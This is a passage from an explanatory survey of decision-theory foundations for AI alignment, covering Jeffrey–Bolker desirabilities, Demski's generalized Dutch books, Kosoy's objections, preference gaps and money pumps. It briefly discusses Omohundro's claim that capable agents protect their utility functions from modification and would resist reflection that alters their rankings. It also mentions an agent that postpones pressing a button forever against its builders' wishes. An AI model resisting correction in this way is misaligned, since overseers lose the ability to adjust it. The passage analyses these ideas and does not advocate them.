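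Demski accepts that agents of the kind he favors could behave like this. Instead of Bolker's conditions, he wants to base them on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. Such an agent may revise its expectations however it likes, so long as a bettor can't too easily exploit them. His *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II* (2017) had already used Dutch-book-style arguments to derive a version of Jeffrey's theory. He treats the behavior as a possible alignment problem, because people who built a system that put off pressing the button forever might strongly object. It is also a problem for the argument that capable agents maximize expected utility, since an agent can be hard to exploit and still do as badly as possible by its own standards.

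### Kosoy's objections

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of AI alignment, thinks Demski makes a weak case for an interesting framework. In a review of his post, she agrees that ontological crises are a real problem but finds only a hint of a solution in Jeffrey and Bolker. In her view, a complete solution would include a specification of the language in which the agent forms propositions, an account of how observations change the desirabilities of those propositions, and a proof of something useful about the resulting agents.

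The complaint about observations is slightly overstated, because standard updating covers any observation the agent could already express. But if the merchant hears for the first time about a mold that spreads between crates, the theory doesn't determine how desirable she should find "late and moldy."

Kosoy also doubts that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions. Theorists don't yet understand agents with computable ones very well, and she would rather study that case properly before generalizing.

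Her most concrete objection uses Demski's button. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random by flipping a coin for each digit of its code, and a machine presses the button on day n if the program halts after n steps. The agent can compute the probability of any finite run of days by running the possible programs for that many steps. But the probability that the machine *ever* presses the button is the probability that a random program halts. This number is called Chaitin's constant, and no program can compute it to arbitrary accuracy. If h is this probability, the agent's prospects on the first day are worth 10h − 10(1 − h) = 20h − 10, so the agent can't compute their value either. Demski's agent could calculate the value of its prospects only because it started with a convenient probability that the button is never pressed.

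A defender of Demski could reply that the agent's probabilities only need to add up for finitely many propositions at a time. Suppose h is about 0.5. The agent could give probability 0.9 to the machine pressing the button eventually, even though its probabilities for the individual days add up to only 0.5. This doesn't conflict with any finite set of its probabilities, and its prospects are worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, which is easy to compute.

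Bolker's continuity condition doesn't allow this. As n grows, the proposition "the machine presses the button by day n, or never does" covers more possibilities, and in the limit all of them, so its desirability must approach that of the tautology, which is 8. Instead it approaches (0.5 × 10 − 0.1 × 10) / 0.6, or about 6.7. The two limits agree only if the probabilities of a press on each day add up to the probability of an eventual press, as countable additivity requires. So in Kosoy's example an agent can have computable desirabilities or satisfy Bolker's conditions, but not both. Demski can choose computable desirabilities, since he prefers logical induction anyway, but then he can't rely on Bolker's theorem.

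Kosoy's remaining objection is that a theorist can deal with ontological crises and keep a utility function. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel describe agents whose hypotheses cover both the physical world and the outputs of computations. One hypothesis may be about particles and another about fields. For each hypothesis, a construction called the bridge transform determines, roughly, which computations the universe runs, and the agent's utility depends on those computations.

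This approach has drawbacks. The agent has to replace ordinary expected values with more cautious ones, based on sets of probability distributions. It must also obey a *monotonicity principle*, which roughly means that it can't prefer that the universe not run a given computation. People who want less suffering seem to have such a preference. In a later review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy calls this problem the strongest objection to the theory and says that every solution she knows "requires biting a strange philosophical bullet".

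Ben Pace, another reviewer, later said he couldn't recall why it mattered that the reductive view assumed computability. Demski answered that he had secretly wanted to make three different points and had set up a false dichotomy to illustrate them. The first is that theorists can define beliefs directly on events, without worlds, and the second is that they can define utility the same way. The third is that an uncomputable utility function seems strange if utility belongs to worlds, but more natural if an agent only has coherent expectations about events. In that case, the function on worlds that would justify those expectations might happen to be uncomputable.

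Kosoy's random program is relevant only to the point about computability. The other two points could be correct and still make little difference if anyone with an algebra of events can construct worlds from it.

### Whether outcomes come back

Mathematicians can construct something like worlds from any Boolean algebra. For each proposition in the algebra, they pick either it or its negation, so that no finite number of the picks contradict each other. A complete set of picks is a *point*. They then replace each proposition with the set of points at which it is true, so "and" becomes the overlap of two sets, "or" becomes their union, and "not" becomes the complement. *On Contextuality as a Feature of Logic and Probability Theory* (Ellingsen, 2026) uses this result, known as Stone's theorem, to turn an algebra of events into sets of global outcomes.

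The construction also works for atomless algebras. In the example of the spinning pointer, each point specifies, for every region of the dial, whether the pointer stops there. The points exist even though no proposition in the algebra is true at just one of them, since every proposition that could be true splits into incompatible parts that are true at different points. According to *De Finetti for mathematics undergraduates* (2021), every probability function on a Boolean algebra, even one that is only finitely additive, corresponds to a countably additive measure on the algebra's points.

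Utility can also be defined on points if probability P and its product with desirability, N = P × V, are both countably additive. Bolker notes that the utility u is then the Radon–Nikodym derivative of N with respect to P. Loosely, u at a point is the value that desirability approaches as the regions around the point shrink.

Suppose the pointer is equally likely to stop anywhere, and the desirability of its stopping between fractions a and b of a full turn is a + b − 1. Stopping between 0.25 and 0.35 has desirability −0.4, and stopping between 0.25 and 0.26 has desirability −0.49. The values approach −0.5 as the interval shrinks toward 0.25, so u(0.25) = −0.5. In general u(x) = 2x − 1, and averaging u over any region gives the region's desirability.

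So we can redescribe an agent that satisfies Bolker's conditions as maximizing expected utility over points. Bolker's standard example of a preference ranking over propositions goes in the opposite direction, by averaging a utility function on points. If the claim that capable agents maximize expected utility requires only that some set of outcomes and some utility function on it exist, then adopting Jeffrey's theory doesn't refute the claim.

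However, the points can't replace the outcomes in the usual argument, because the agent's preferences don't determine the utility of any particular point on the dial. Setting u(0.25) to a million wouldn't change the desirability of any region, since a single point has probability zero. The different pairs of P and V that fit an agent's preferences also give different functions on points. An atomless algebra has no propositions for single points, so the agent has no preferences between them.

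Some points don't describe a possible course of events. An algebra for Demski's button contains "I press on day n" for every n, and "I press eventually". At one of its points, "I press eventually" is true and "I press on day n" is false for every n. No finite number of these truth values contradict each other, so Stone's construction includes the point. If probabilities are countably additive, all such points together have probability zero. But the agent that gave 0.9 to an eventual press and only 0.5 to all the days together has put the remaining 0.4 on these points. Demski compares an agent that wrongly believes it will stop procrastinating to someone who believes in nonstandard numbers, since neither belief leads to a contradiction.

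Points also depend on which algebra the theorist started with. *Subjective inference* (Mackenzie, 2025) describes a market for bets on where a champion archer will first hit the target. A complete outcome in this market is a spot on the target. One bettor thinks there is an 80% chance that the champion is sober. He gives a sober champion a 90% chance of hitting the bullseye and a drunk one a 25% chance, so his overall probability of a bullseye is 77%. On the morning of the contest he sees that the champion is drunk, and his probability falls to 25%, even though he hasn't ruled out any spot. The market offers no bet on drunkenness, so Mackenzie represents what the bettor saw by splitting every spot in two, one for a sober champion and one for a drunk one.

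The same thing can happen to utilities. Suppose a spectator has the bettor's beliefs and values a bullseye at 10 if the champion is sober and at 2 if he is drunk. In the market's algebra, a spot in the bullseye has a utility of (0.72 × 10 + 0.05 × 2) / 0.77, or about 9.5. When she sees that he is drunk, it falls to 2, although her desires haven't changed. So the spot's earlier utility was an average, like that of "wet" in the umbrella example, and a spot on the target isn't a final outcome in Gustafsson's sense. A theorist can add sobriety to the algebra, but the agent may later draw another distinction that matters to it, and the theorist will then have to split the new points too.

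Stone's construction also requires one algebra in which the agent can combine any two propositions, and quantum mechanics doesn't provide this. Ellingsen illustrates the difficulty with a game. Alice has envelopes A0 and A1, Bob has B0 and B1, and each of them opens one envelope and finds a 0 or a 1. Suppose the two numbers always match, unless they open A1 and B1, in which case the numbers always differ. If A0 contains a 1, then so do B0 and B1. But if B0 contains a 1, so does A1, which means B1 must contain a 0. Starting with a 0 leads to a similar contradiction. So no way of filling all four envelopes fits these results, even though each pair they can open has ordinary probabilities.

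Quantum measurements show weaker versions of this pattern. Global outcomes do disappear in these cases, but Bolker's theorem doesn't apply because it assumes a Boolean algebra. Bolker has asked whether anyone can find a useful decision theory for the structures that occur in quantum mechanics.

### Agents that split their options

London and Mohseni treat Bolker's full algebra as an ideal. They model agents who have a smaller algebra and can enlarge it by thinking harder about their options, and they ask when this is worth doing.

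In one example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange, and each sees only two possibilities, dividing it or fighting over it. On reflection, they notice they can divide it in different ways. The arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind, so dividing it that way suits both better than a generic split.

Formally, the agent takes an act A and splits it into "A and B₁" and "A and B₂", where B₁ and B₂ are propositions it hadn't considered before. It can't know beforehand which distinction it will find. But it has a probability distribution over what it might conclude, namely the desirabilities u₁ and u₂ of the two finer acts and how likely each is to be the way A comes about. London and Mohseni make two main assumptions about this distribution:

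- *Refinement reflection.* The agent's present desirability for A equals the desirability it expects A to have after the split. If q is the probability of B₁ given A, then U₀(A) is the expected value of qu₁ + (1 − q)u₂.
- *Refinement uncertainty.* The agent gives some positive probability to finding that u₁ and u₂ differ.

If A is the agent's best option and thinking uses no resources, splitting A strictly raises the expected desirability of the best option available. The proof uses the fact that the larger of two numbers is never below their weighted average, and is strictly above it if the numbers differ and both have positive weight. By reflection, the expected weighted average of the two parts' desirabilities equals A's present desirability. After the split, the agent can choose the better part instead of getting the average.

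For example, suppose the arborist values "divide the orange" at 5 and prefers it to fighting. She thinks it equally likely that two ways of dividing it are both worth 5, or that one is worth 8 and the other 2. In the second case, she thinks an unspecified division is equally likely to be worth 8 or 2, so her expectation for dividing is still 5. But if she first finds out what each way is worth and then picks the better one, she expects at least 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 8 = 6.5. She should therefore be willing to spend time and effort worth up to 1.5 on thinking it through. London and Mohseni show that if each further split lowers utility by a fixed amount and the expected gains shrink toward zero, the agent should keep splitting until the next expected gain is smaller than that amount.

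The gain depends on whether the agent can choose between the finer propositions. The arborist can propose a particular division, but the umbrella's owner gained nothing by distinguishing "wet with a working phone" from "wet with a dead phone" because she can't choose between them. The theorem is therefore mostly about finding new options. London and Mohseni compare it to option value, the value of keeping a choice open.

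The model also extends to agents that don't weigh their values against each other. An agent might prefer one act for its honesty and another for its compassion, with no exchange rate between the two. Unless it rules this out in advance, it has some chance of discovering a version of one act that is better in both respects, which it could then choose without an exchange rate. This can remove a particular gap in its preferences, but not gaps in general, since more specific versions of the acts may conflict in the same way.

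London and Mohseni also claim that if one player in a zero-sum game splits an option, the players can expect their best joint result to improve. The theorem requires the players to believe that the resulting changes in their payoffs need not be perfectly opposed. But the proof relies on the stronger assumption that the changes are not negatively correlated.

The reflection assumption partly answers Kosoy. It limits how desirabilities can change when new propositions are added, since the agent can't expect A to turn out better or worse than it now thinks. But it doesn't determine how much the merchant should mind the mold. London and Mohseni take the conclusions she might reach as given and don't provide a language for the new propositions.

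Their result also seems to conflict with Omohundro's prediction that almost all capable systems will protect their utility functions from modification. London and Mohseni conclude that an agent does better in expectation if it treats its utilities as provisional and refines them before maximizing them. There is no conflict if the agent only adds desirabilities for propositions it hadn't ranked before. In their model, though, reflection can also change the desirability of the original act. The arborist might decide that every way of dividing the orange is worse than fighting, which reverses her earlier ranking.

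London and Mohseni measure the benefit of reflection by the utilities the agent has afterward. That makes sense if the agent sees those utilities as better estimates of what it already cares about. If it treats its present utilities as final, as Omohundro's chess robot does, it has no reason to judge success by the later ones. It would also have reason to resist any reflection that might change how it ranks its current options.

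## Sure-loss arguments when the things traded are propositions

A dean can hand over a contract, and a bookie can sell a lottery ticket, but it is harder to see how anyone could sell the merchant "the shipment is late". If the shipment is late, it is late whether or not she pays, and if it is on time, no trader can make it late. Propositions like "I send the goods by rail" are easier to trade, because the choice is hers and a railway company can charge her for it. But she also ranks propositions that nobody can bring about, and a sure-loss argument for the desirability rule has to cover those too.

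In *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II*, Demski treats the trades as hypothetical questions. The agent imagines holding a proposition and considers which others it would rather hold. Holding a proposition means roughly that the proposition is true and nothing more specific is settled yet. Money and bets are "totally imaginary objects" added to propositions the agent already understands. Demski shows that an agent can avoid sure losses in this game exactly when its preferences fit the desirability rule.

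### Demski's game

The agent faces a set of propositions and must pick at least one. If it picks several, it would be content with any of them. The propositions may overlap, so it can compare being a bank teller with being a feminist bank teller. A ≽ B means that A is among its picks when the options are A and B.

To this Demski adds money and contracts, where a contract pays a fixed sum if a given proposition turns out to be true. What the agent holds at any time is a *prospect*, made up of a proposition, a sum of money and a collection of contracts. He assumes the following about prospects:

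- More money is better if everything else is the same, and adding the same sum to every option changes no choice.
- If the agent is content with either of two options, any charge on one of them, however small, makes it choose the other.
- If the agent strictly prefers an option, it will pay some small sum for it. A large enough sum can reverse any preference.
- The value of a contract doesn't depend on how much money or which other contracts the agent has.

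Sums of money can be infinite or infinitesimal, which Demski uses to prove that any way of choosing between propositions can be extended to prospects under these assumptions. In his construction, the agent compares infinite sums first, then propositions, then ordinary sums, so a penny only breaks ties. The assumptions about money therefore don't exclude any preferences between propositions at the outset.

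The bookie gives the agent a starting prospect and then makes a series of offers. Each offer must include whatever the agent is holding, so the agent can always decline. If the agent is content with several options, the bookie chooses among them. After the offers, the bookie tests propositions. If the agent holds A and the bookie tests B, the agent ends up with either "A and B" or "A and not B", and any contracts that the result triggers pay out.

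Suppose the agent pays $10 for a contract that pays $1 if it rains, and the rain test comes out true. The agent is $9 poorer than if it had declined and the test had come out the same way, so it has regret. But if it had instead traded for the proposition "it rains", the test would have come out true because of the trade, and it would make no sense to assume the same result without it. So when the agent has changed propositions, Demski compares its final position with every result that the starting prospect could have produced under the same tests. The agent has regret only if its final position is no better than any of them. A *generalized Dutch book* is a strategy for the bookie that leaves the agent with regret however the tests turn out, and strictly worse off in at least one case.

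Demski would rather have compared the agent with agents that have different preferences. But a bookie could reward agents for having silly preferences, and then agents without them would count as having lost something.

### Proofs of transitivity and averaging

Suppose A ≽ B and B ≽ C, but not A ≽ C. The agent must choose at least one of A and C, so it strictly prefers C to A. The bookie starts it with C and offers B, then A. The agent weakly prefers each new proposition to the one it holds, so the bookie can get it to switch. Because it strictly prefers C to A, it will then pay a small sum, say a penny, to switch back to C. It ends up where it started with a penny less, whatever the test results. An agent immune to generalized Dutch books must therefore have transitive preferences.

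Let A be "the goods go by road" and B be "the goods go by rail", which are incompatible, and suppose the merchant likes road at least as much as rail. Averaging then requires "road or rail" to rank no higher than road and no lower than rail. There are two violations to rule out. Either "road or rail" ranks above road, and therefore also above rail by transitivity, or it ranks below rail, and therefore also below road.

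In one case, the merchant ranks "road or rail" above both "road" and "rail". The bookie must start her with whichever of the two she likes at least as much as the other, say "road". She pays a penny to switch to "road or rail", and the bookie then tests whether the goods go by road. She ends up with either road less a penny or rail less a penny, both of which are worse than keeping "road" and the penny. The starting option matters because if she preferred road by more than a penny and had started with "rail", she might have ended up with road less a penny, which she prefers to rail.

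In the other, "road or rail" ranks below both "road" and "rail". The bookie starts her with "road or rail" and charges her a penny to swap it for "rail", so she ends up with rail less a penny. If she had declined, the test would have left her with either road or rail, and she would still have her penny. Either outcome is better than rail less a penny.

Bolker's version of averaging is slightly stronger. If the merchant strictly prefers road to rail, then "road or rail" must rank strictly between them. That it ranks below "road" follows from playing the first game without the fee. If she were indifferent between the two, the bookie could switch her from "road" to "road or rail" for free, and the test would leave her either where she started or with rail, which is worse. That it ranks above "rail" follows once every possible proposition has positive probability, which Demski proves using contracts.

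### Prices, probabilities and the desirability rule

Demski defines the probability of A as the value to the agent of a contract that pays $1 if A is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* lists the usual axioms: probabilities lie between 0 and 1, a tautology has probability 1, and the probabilities of incompatible propositions add up. Suppose the merchant values a $1 contract on road at 40 cents and one on rail at 30 cents, but one on "road or rail" at only 60 cents. The bookie sells her the first two for 70 cents and buys the third from her for 60. The payouts cancel whatever happens, so she loses 10 cents.

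Demski derives these axioms and adds that only the impossible proposition has probability zero. If the agent gave probability zero to something possible, it would give away a $1 contract on it. It would then lose a dollar if the proposition were true and gain nothing otherwise. He also lets the agent hold fractions of contracts and proves that a contract paying m dollars if A is true is worth m × P(A).

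He then proves the desirability rule. If a sum of money can exactly match the value of each proposition, a shorter version of the argument works with an insurance contract. Let the tautology have desirability 0, "on time" 2 and "late" −2, all measured in dollars. The merchant is given a package of the tautology and a contract under which she pays $2 if the shipment is on time and receives $2 if it is late. The test will leave her with either "on time, less $2" or "late, plus $2", each worth 0 to her.

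The package must then also be worth 0. If she valued it at 50 cents, the bookie could start her with "on time, less $2", which is worth 0, and charge her a penny to swap it for the package. After the test she would have either "on time, less $2.01" or "late, plus $1.99", each worth a penny less than what she gave up. If she valued it at less than 0, the bookie could start her with the package and charge her a penny to swap it for "on time, less $2", and she would lose the same amount.

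But the package is also worth the desirability of the tautology minus 2 × P(on time) plus 2 × P(late). So the desirability of the tautology must equal 2 × P(on time) − 2 × P(late), which is the probability-weighted average of the two desirabilities. The same argument works for any finite division of the possibilities. We can divide them into A, B and neither, or into "A or B" and neither. Each division gives an expression for the desirability of the tautology, and setting the two equal gives

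P(A or B) × V(A or B) = P(A) × V(A) + P(B) × V(B),

which is the desirability rule.

Conversely, Demski's last theorem shows that if an agent's preferences between propositions fit some P and V of this kind, the agent can extend them to money and contracts without becoming vulnerable to a generalized Dutch book. It does this by adding the expected payouts to the desirabilities. It then never accepts a trade that lowers expected value, and a generalized Dutch book would need at least one such trade.

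### Comparison with Bolker's theorem

Demski needs much less from the algebra of propositions than Bolker does. The algebra doesn't have to be atomless, so the merchant's fifteen propositions are enough. Demski also doesn't assume continuity. The drawback is that probabilities and desirabilities may be *nonstandard*, meaning infinite or infinitesimal, but this lets "The pointer stops at exactly 90 degrees" stay in the algebra with an infinitesimal probability, whereas Bolker had to leave it out.

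An agent with nonstandard desirabilities may refuse to risk its life for any finite sum, however small the risk. Gustafsson shows only that such agents will pay a fixed fee to avoid an arbitrarily small chance of disaster, which falls just short of a money pump. Bales points out that this isn't a guaranteed loss, and that a capable AI might well behave this way. A system that gave infinite weight to the suffering of infinitely many people would pay a penny to lower the chance of that suffering by any amount. A swindler couldn't easily exploit this, because the system would also consider what else it could do with the money.

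Demski doesn't expect his numbers to be unique either, and the merchant's two descriptions from Bolker's theory show why. On one she would pay up to 50 cents for a $1 contract on "on time", and on the other up to 60 cents. Both descriptions obey the desirability rule, so by Demski's last theorem both ways of pricing contracts are safe from generalized Dutch books. Sure-loss arguments therefore can't determine what she believes. We could determine it from her answers about contracts, but those answers contain information that her preferences between the fifteen propositions don't.

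### When "I lose a penny" is a proposition

Demski is uneasy about the set-up. He had to change the assumptions about money as he went along to make the proofs work, and he wonders whether slightly different definitions would have led to a different decision theory.

The assumptions look more doubtful if some of the agent's propositions are about money. "On time, less a penny" is then just the proposition "the shipment is on time and I lose a penny", which already has a place in the merchant's ranking. Jeffrey's theory doesn't require it to rank below "on time". Suppose the safe road has a penny toll and the rough road is free. Learning that the shipment is on time and that she paid a penny is then better news than learning only that it is on time, because the toll suggests that the goods took the safe road and are intact. And if A is "I spend nothing today", then "A, less a penny" is a contradiction.

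Demski's use of a penny therefore works only if losing it is possible whatever else is true, and is not evidence about anything else the merchant cares about. Schwarz points out a similar problem with bets. An agent may be very confident of a proposition and still be right not to pay much for a bet on it, if buying the bet would make the proposition false.

Demski avoids these problems by keeping money outside the algebra. But Jeffrey's agent was supposed to be able to have preferences about anything it could think about, and Demski's agents can't think about their own money in the same way. Demski suggests that money makes good behavior "contagious", meaning that if the agent cares about one thing roughly independently of everything else, we can use that thing to argue for consistency everywhere else. To apply this argument to an AI system, someone would first have to find something the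 system cares about in this way.

Another objection, which the philosopher Frederic Schick pressed in *Dutch Bookies and Money Pumps* (1986), is to the assumption that the agent values each contract separately. The merchant valued contracts on road and rail at 40 and 30 cents, but a contract on "road or rail" at 60. If she also values the *pair* at 60 cents, then after buying the road contract for 40 she will offer only 20 for the rail contract, and she loses nothing. *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory* traces the objection back to Henry Kyburg in 1978, but still finds more value in Dutch book arguments than most critics do. In an extreme case from Schwarz, someone who has bet heavily that she will buy no more bets today may refuse every further bet, whatever she thinks of its odds.

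The objection is stronger when contracts are described by propositions. "I hold both contracts" has its own desirability, and the desirability rule doesn't require this to equal the sum of the desirabilities of holding each contract. The proofs of transitivity and averaging don't use contracts, so the objection doesn't affect them, but the derivation of probabilities fails. Demski's version assumes that contracts are valued separately, where Bolker's assumes impartiality. Demski's assumption is easier to picture, but it isn't clearly easier to justify.

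Demski's agents also ignore their past choices, so they can't notice that they are repeating a cycle of trades and stop. In the comments on his post, Demski describes a theory by the economist John Quiggin in which the bookie must keep every earlier offer open. This blocks the money-pump argument for transitivity, because the agent can always go back to something it gave up. Quiggin's agents can have different utility functions for different sets of options, as long as sets with the same best achievable outcome share a utility function.

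Gustafsson has a money pump that works on agents who look ahead. The dean tells the professor the whole plan in advance. The professor can pay $20 now to keep contract A and end the meeting. If he refuses, the dean will offer to swap A for B. If he refuses that too, the dean will offer to swap A for C. The professor prefers B to C, C to A, and A to B, and he works backward. At the last step he would take C, so at the middle step he would be choosing between B and C, and would take B. At the first step he is therefore choosing between A less $20 and B. He prefers A even at that price, so he pays for a contract he already had.

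The professor might object that paying for something he could have kept is worse than just having A with $20 less. In Jeffrey's theory, this is a more specific proposition, and he can rank it wherever he likes, subject to averaging. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care about this for its own sake, since the professor knows that, given his preferences, he can't keep A for free. But he admits that this restricts the content of preferences, while purely formal decision theory does not. An AI system could easily violate the restriction.

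Demski also acknowledges that his arguments need the pumps to be possible, and calls this a substantial assumption. It is false for many propositions, including "the shipment is late", because nobody can take away the merchant's on-time shipment and give her "on time or late" instead. Bales argues that an AI gains nothing from being immune to purely hypothetical exploitation, and most of Demski's games are purely hypothetical. The games can show that preferences are inconsistent, but for most propositions they don't describe a loss that a competitor or a training process could detect. The exceptions are propositions that the agent or a trading partner can make true, such as "I send the goods by rail". Demski considers presenting his argument to an agent's designer instead of the agent, but he can't say why the designer should care about these particular hypotheticals.

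### Completeness

Demski requires the agent to pick something from every set of options, and thinks "the agent has to make a choice" is a decent justification for completeness. The philosopher Elliott Thornley disagreed in 2023. Someone who has to choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may just pick one. We can test whether she is indifferent by adding a dollar to the egg. If she is, she will now prefer the egg. If she still has no preference, she has a *preferential gap*, and her preferences are incomplete.

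Demski's set-up excludes such gaps through the assumption that any charge on one of two acceptable options makes the agent choose the other. Forcing a choice does not exclude them. The egg's owner violates this assumption. If we treated her gaps as ties, she would also violate transitivity, since she would like the egg less a dollar at least as much as the album, and the album at least as much as the egg, but prefer the egg to the egg less a dollar.

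In the corresponding pump, the owner starts with the egg (A) and can swap it for the album (B), then swap B for the egg less a dollar (A−). She has no preference against either swap, so she may make both and end up with A− when she could have kept A. But she may also stop at B, and then she has lost nothing by her own preferences. Gustafsson calls such pumps non-forcing. In Demski's game, the bookie chooses whenever the agent has no preference, so the pump always works. Demski justifies this rule by saying that we would condemn an agent that had even a chance of being exploited.

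Thornley used this case in a broader attack on the claim that certain theorems show that agents who can't be represented as expected utility maximizers are liable to sure losses. Writers on AI safety often make this claim, but he went through the theorems they cite and found none that shows this. The representation theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey aren't about losses. Ordinary Dutch book theorems are, but they constrain only beliefs. The complete class theorem concerns policies that do worse than another policy in some circumstances and better in none, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. He also accused Omohundro of overlooking completeness in a 2007 paper, and so of treating a ban on cycles as if it were transitivity. Demski's theorems come closer to what these writers need, because they connect losses to preferences as well as beliefs,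 but they too assume completeness.

Thornley argues that agents with gaps can protect themselves by never choosing an option worse than one they have already turned down. The egg's owner may swap the egg for the album, but she will then refuse to swap the album for the egg less a dollar. He also argues that this policy never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided its strict preferences are transitive, it knows all the offers in advance, and it can predict its later choices. Suppose the agent turns down A and then has to choose between B and C. The policy could conflict with its preferences only if it preferred B to C and B was worse than A. By transitivity, C would then also be worse than A. But the agent would have foreseen that both remaining options were worse than A, so it would not have turned A down.

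Gustafsson has a more elaborate pump that forces the loss unless the agent has a policy like Thornley's. The exploiter announces up to four offers to the egg's owner and stops after the first one she accepts:

1. pay $1 and keep the egg;
2. pay $2 and keep the egg;
3. swap the egg for the album;
4. swap the egg for the album less $1.

She might accept or refuse the fourth offer, so if she refuses the third, she could end up with the album less $1 when she could have had the album. She would therefore accept the third. This means that at the second offer she chooses between the egg less $2 and the album, and she might choose either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks leaving her with the egg less $2, with no chance of anything she prefers to the egg less $1, so a cautious owner would accept it and pay the dollar. If she follows Thornley's policy, however, she can safely refuse the first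 offer, because she knows she will then refuse the second too.

Gustafsson discusses a similar approach, on which agents stick to a plan as long as they don't prefer to abandon it, and replies that rationality can't *require* this. By the fourth offer, the album is no longer available on its own, so having turned it down gives her no reason to refuse the album less $1. This is a reasonable point about rationality, but it doesn't help much with predicting what AI systems will do. A system could follow the policy because its designers or its training made it do so, even if rationality didn't require it. It would need to remember what it had turned down, which doesn't seem especially difficult.

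Gustafsson's full arguments for transitivity, continuity and the version of independence used in expected utility theory all assume completeness. Without it, he still has arguments against circular preferences and for a weaker version of independence, on which an agent who prefers A to B never prefers a gamble between B and C to the same gamble with A in place of B. Demski's argument for averaging also needs completeness. If the merchant has a gap between road and rail and prefers "road or rail" to both, she may pay a penny to trade "road" for "road or rail" and end up with rail less a penny. She doesn't consider that worse than road, so there is at least one case in which she doesn't regret the trade.

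### The dispute after Thornley

Yudkowsky replied to Thornley in a comment that an exploiter can treat a preference gap between two goods as permission to swap them in whichever direction helps complete a cycle. He said that adding this money pump and the usual one for transitivity to the complete class theorem would produce the kind of theorem that Thornley said did not exist. Thornley answered that the usual pump rules out only cycles, and that his policy blocks the pump that exploits gaps. Yudkowsky responded that nobody can exploit a rock, because it has no preferences, but that this hardly refutes claims about powerful agents. He asked for a concrete case in which a capable agent with gaps behaves inconsistently without doing worse by its own standards.

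Another commenter suggested an agent that owns apples and bananas, prefers one bundle to another only if it contains at least as much of both fruits and more of one, and follows Thornley's policy. If it has 3 apples and 1 banana, it may trade them for 1 apple and 3 bananas. It will then refuse to trade those for 2 apples and 1 banana, which is worse than what it started with. But if it had never owned the first bundle, it might have accepted that trade. No utility function on bundles fits this behavior. The function would have to assign the first two bundles equal utility, because the agent is willing to choose either, and the third less utility than the first. The agent should then never choose the third over the second. This seems to answer Yudkowsky's question, at least for agents that care only about which fruit they end up with.

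It is less clear how much the difference matters. Someone who saw only one series of trades might mistake the fruit agent for an ordinary expected utility maximizer that was indifferent between the first two bundles. One participant thought an agent with a gap would differ only slightly from a maximizer. Thornley agreed about a single gap, but pointed out that an agent can have any number of them. He also conceded that people who tried to build the most powerful agent they could, without understanding it well, might end up with something close to a maximizer. He was mainly disputing the claim that the threat of money pumps would later turn a powerful agent with gaps into a maximizer.

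Bales suspects that the pump for completeness works when the aim is to model behavior rather than judge whether it is rational, but he doesn't defend this in detail. His main objections apply even if every pump works, because capable systems may have better things to do than make themselves immune to pumps. Company boards face strong competition, yet they decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles. On a board of three, one majority may prefer X to Y, another Y to Z, and a third Z to X. Real exploiters mostly use lies, threats and better information, and consistent preferences offer little protection against these.

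An AI with cyclic preferences may not want a consistent successor. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A successor that preferred A to C would pay to move from C to A, which the original would see as a change for the worse. Bales still thinks that pressure against exploitation will push AI systems *toward* expected utility maximization, especially in situations they often face, but step three of the argument needs a much stronger claim.

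### Propositions an agent has not thought through

Gustafsson takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options if one compared them, much as a calculator has a method for adding numbers without storing every sum. So although the merchant has never compared "the goods go by sea" with "the goods go by rail", she has a gap only if, after comparing them, she would still rank neither at least as high as the other.

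Gustafsson's definition works well for eggs and albums, but whether it works for propositions that can always be divided further is less clear. "By sea" covers storms, crews and ports, and each of these covers more specific possibilities. The merchant might have no preference after a minute's thought, prefer sea after an hour, and prefer rail after a day, whereas a calculator gives the same sum however long we wait. The definition gives a single answer only if her ranking settles or if we specify how long she should think. Atomlessness doesn't by itself create gaps, since Bolker's agents have a definite desirability for every proposition, however vague. The difficulty arises for agents that still have to work those desirabilities out.

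Thornley's policy can also conflict with an agent's preferences if they change. Suppose the merchant has no preference yet between sea and rail, and turns down sea in favor of rail. Overnight she thinks about strikes and storms, and concludes that sea is better by $5. In the morning the shipping company offers to switch her to sea for a $1 fee. By her new ranking, sea with the fee is worse than sea without it, which she turned down, so the policy forbids the switch. But she now prefers sea with the fee to rail by $4. Thornley's proof that the policy never conflicts with an agent's preferences doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the preferences stay the same.

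If she accepts, she gives up A for B and then pays to get A back, like the egg's owner who fell for the money pump. An observer who saw only the trades couldn't tell whether she had been exploited or had learned something. A trader who could predict her conclusions might charge her every time she changed her mind. But Gustafsson doesn't count losses to a better-informed trader as a sign of irrationality.

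## Choices made in sequence

The merchant who switched from rail to sea overnight had thought harder about strikes and storms. An agent can also abandon a plan just because it has learned something it was waiting to learn, without rethinking anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes how a series of choices can serve someone badly even when each choice seems well suited to her concerns. Money pumps exploit faults in a fixed set of preferences, such as cycles. Sequential choice is a separate test, because an agent could satisfy all of Bolker's conditions on both Monday and Tuesday but rank the same plans differently on the two days.

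### Trees, plans and dynamic consistency

A *decision tree* is a diagram of choices and discoveries in the order they may happen. At a choice node the agent decides which branch to follow, and at a natural node it learns something about the world. A *plan* specifies one move for every choice node that the agent could reach by following it.

Suppose the merchant will hear tomorrow whether her shipment is late, and will then sell it either to a grocer or at auction. Her tree starts with a natural node, where she learns whether E, "the shipment is late", is true. Each answer leads to a choice node. She gives the four possible results these values and probabilities:

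| | Sold to the grocer | Sold at auction |
|---|---|---|
| Late (E) | A: value 0, probability 0.05 | C: value 1, probability 0.45 |
| On time (not E) | B: value 10, probability 0.45 | D: value 11, probability 0.05 |

She has four plans: the grocer either way, the auction either way, and two mixed plans that depend on the news.

Huttegger and Rothfus call an agent *dynamically consistent* if, whenever it finds a plan acceptable at one node, it also finds the rest of the plan acceptable at any later node the plan can lead to. For an agent that maximizes desirability, the acceptable plans are the ones with the highest desirability. The agent updates by conditioning on what it learns.

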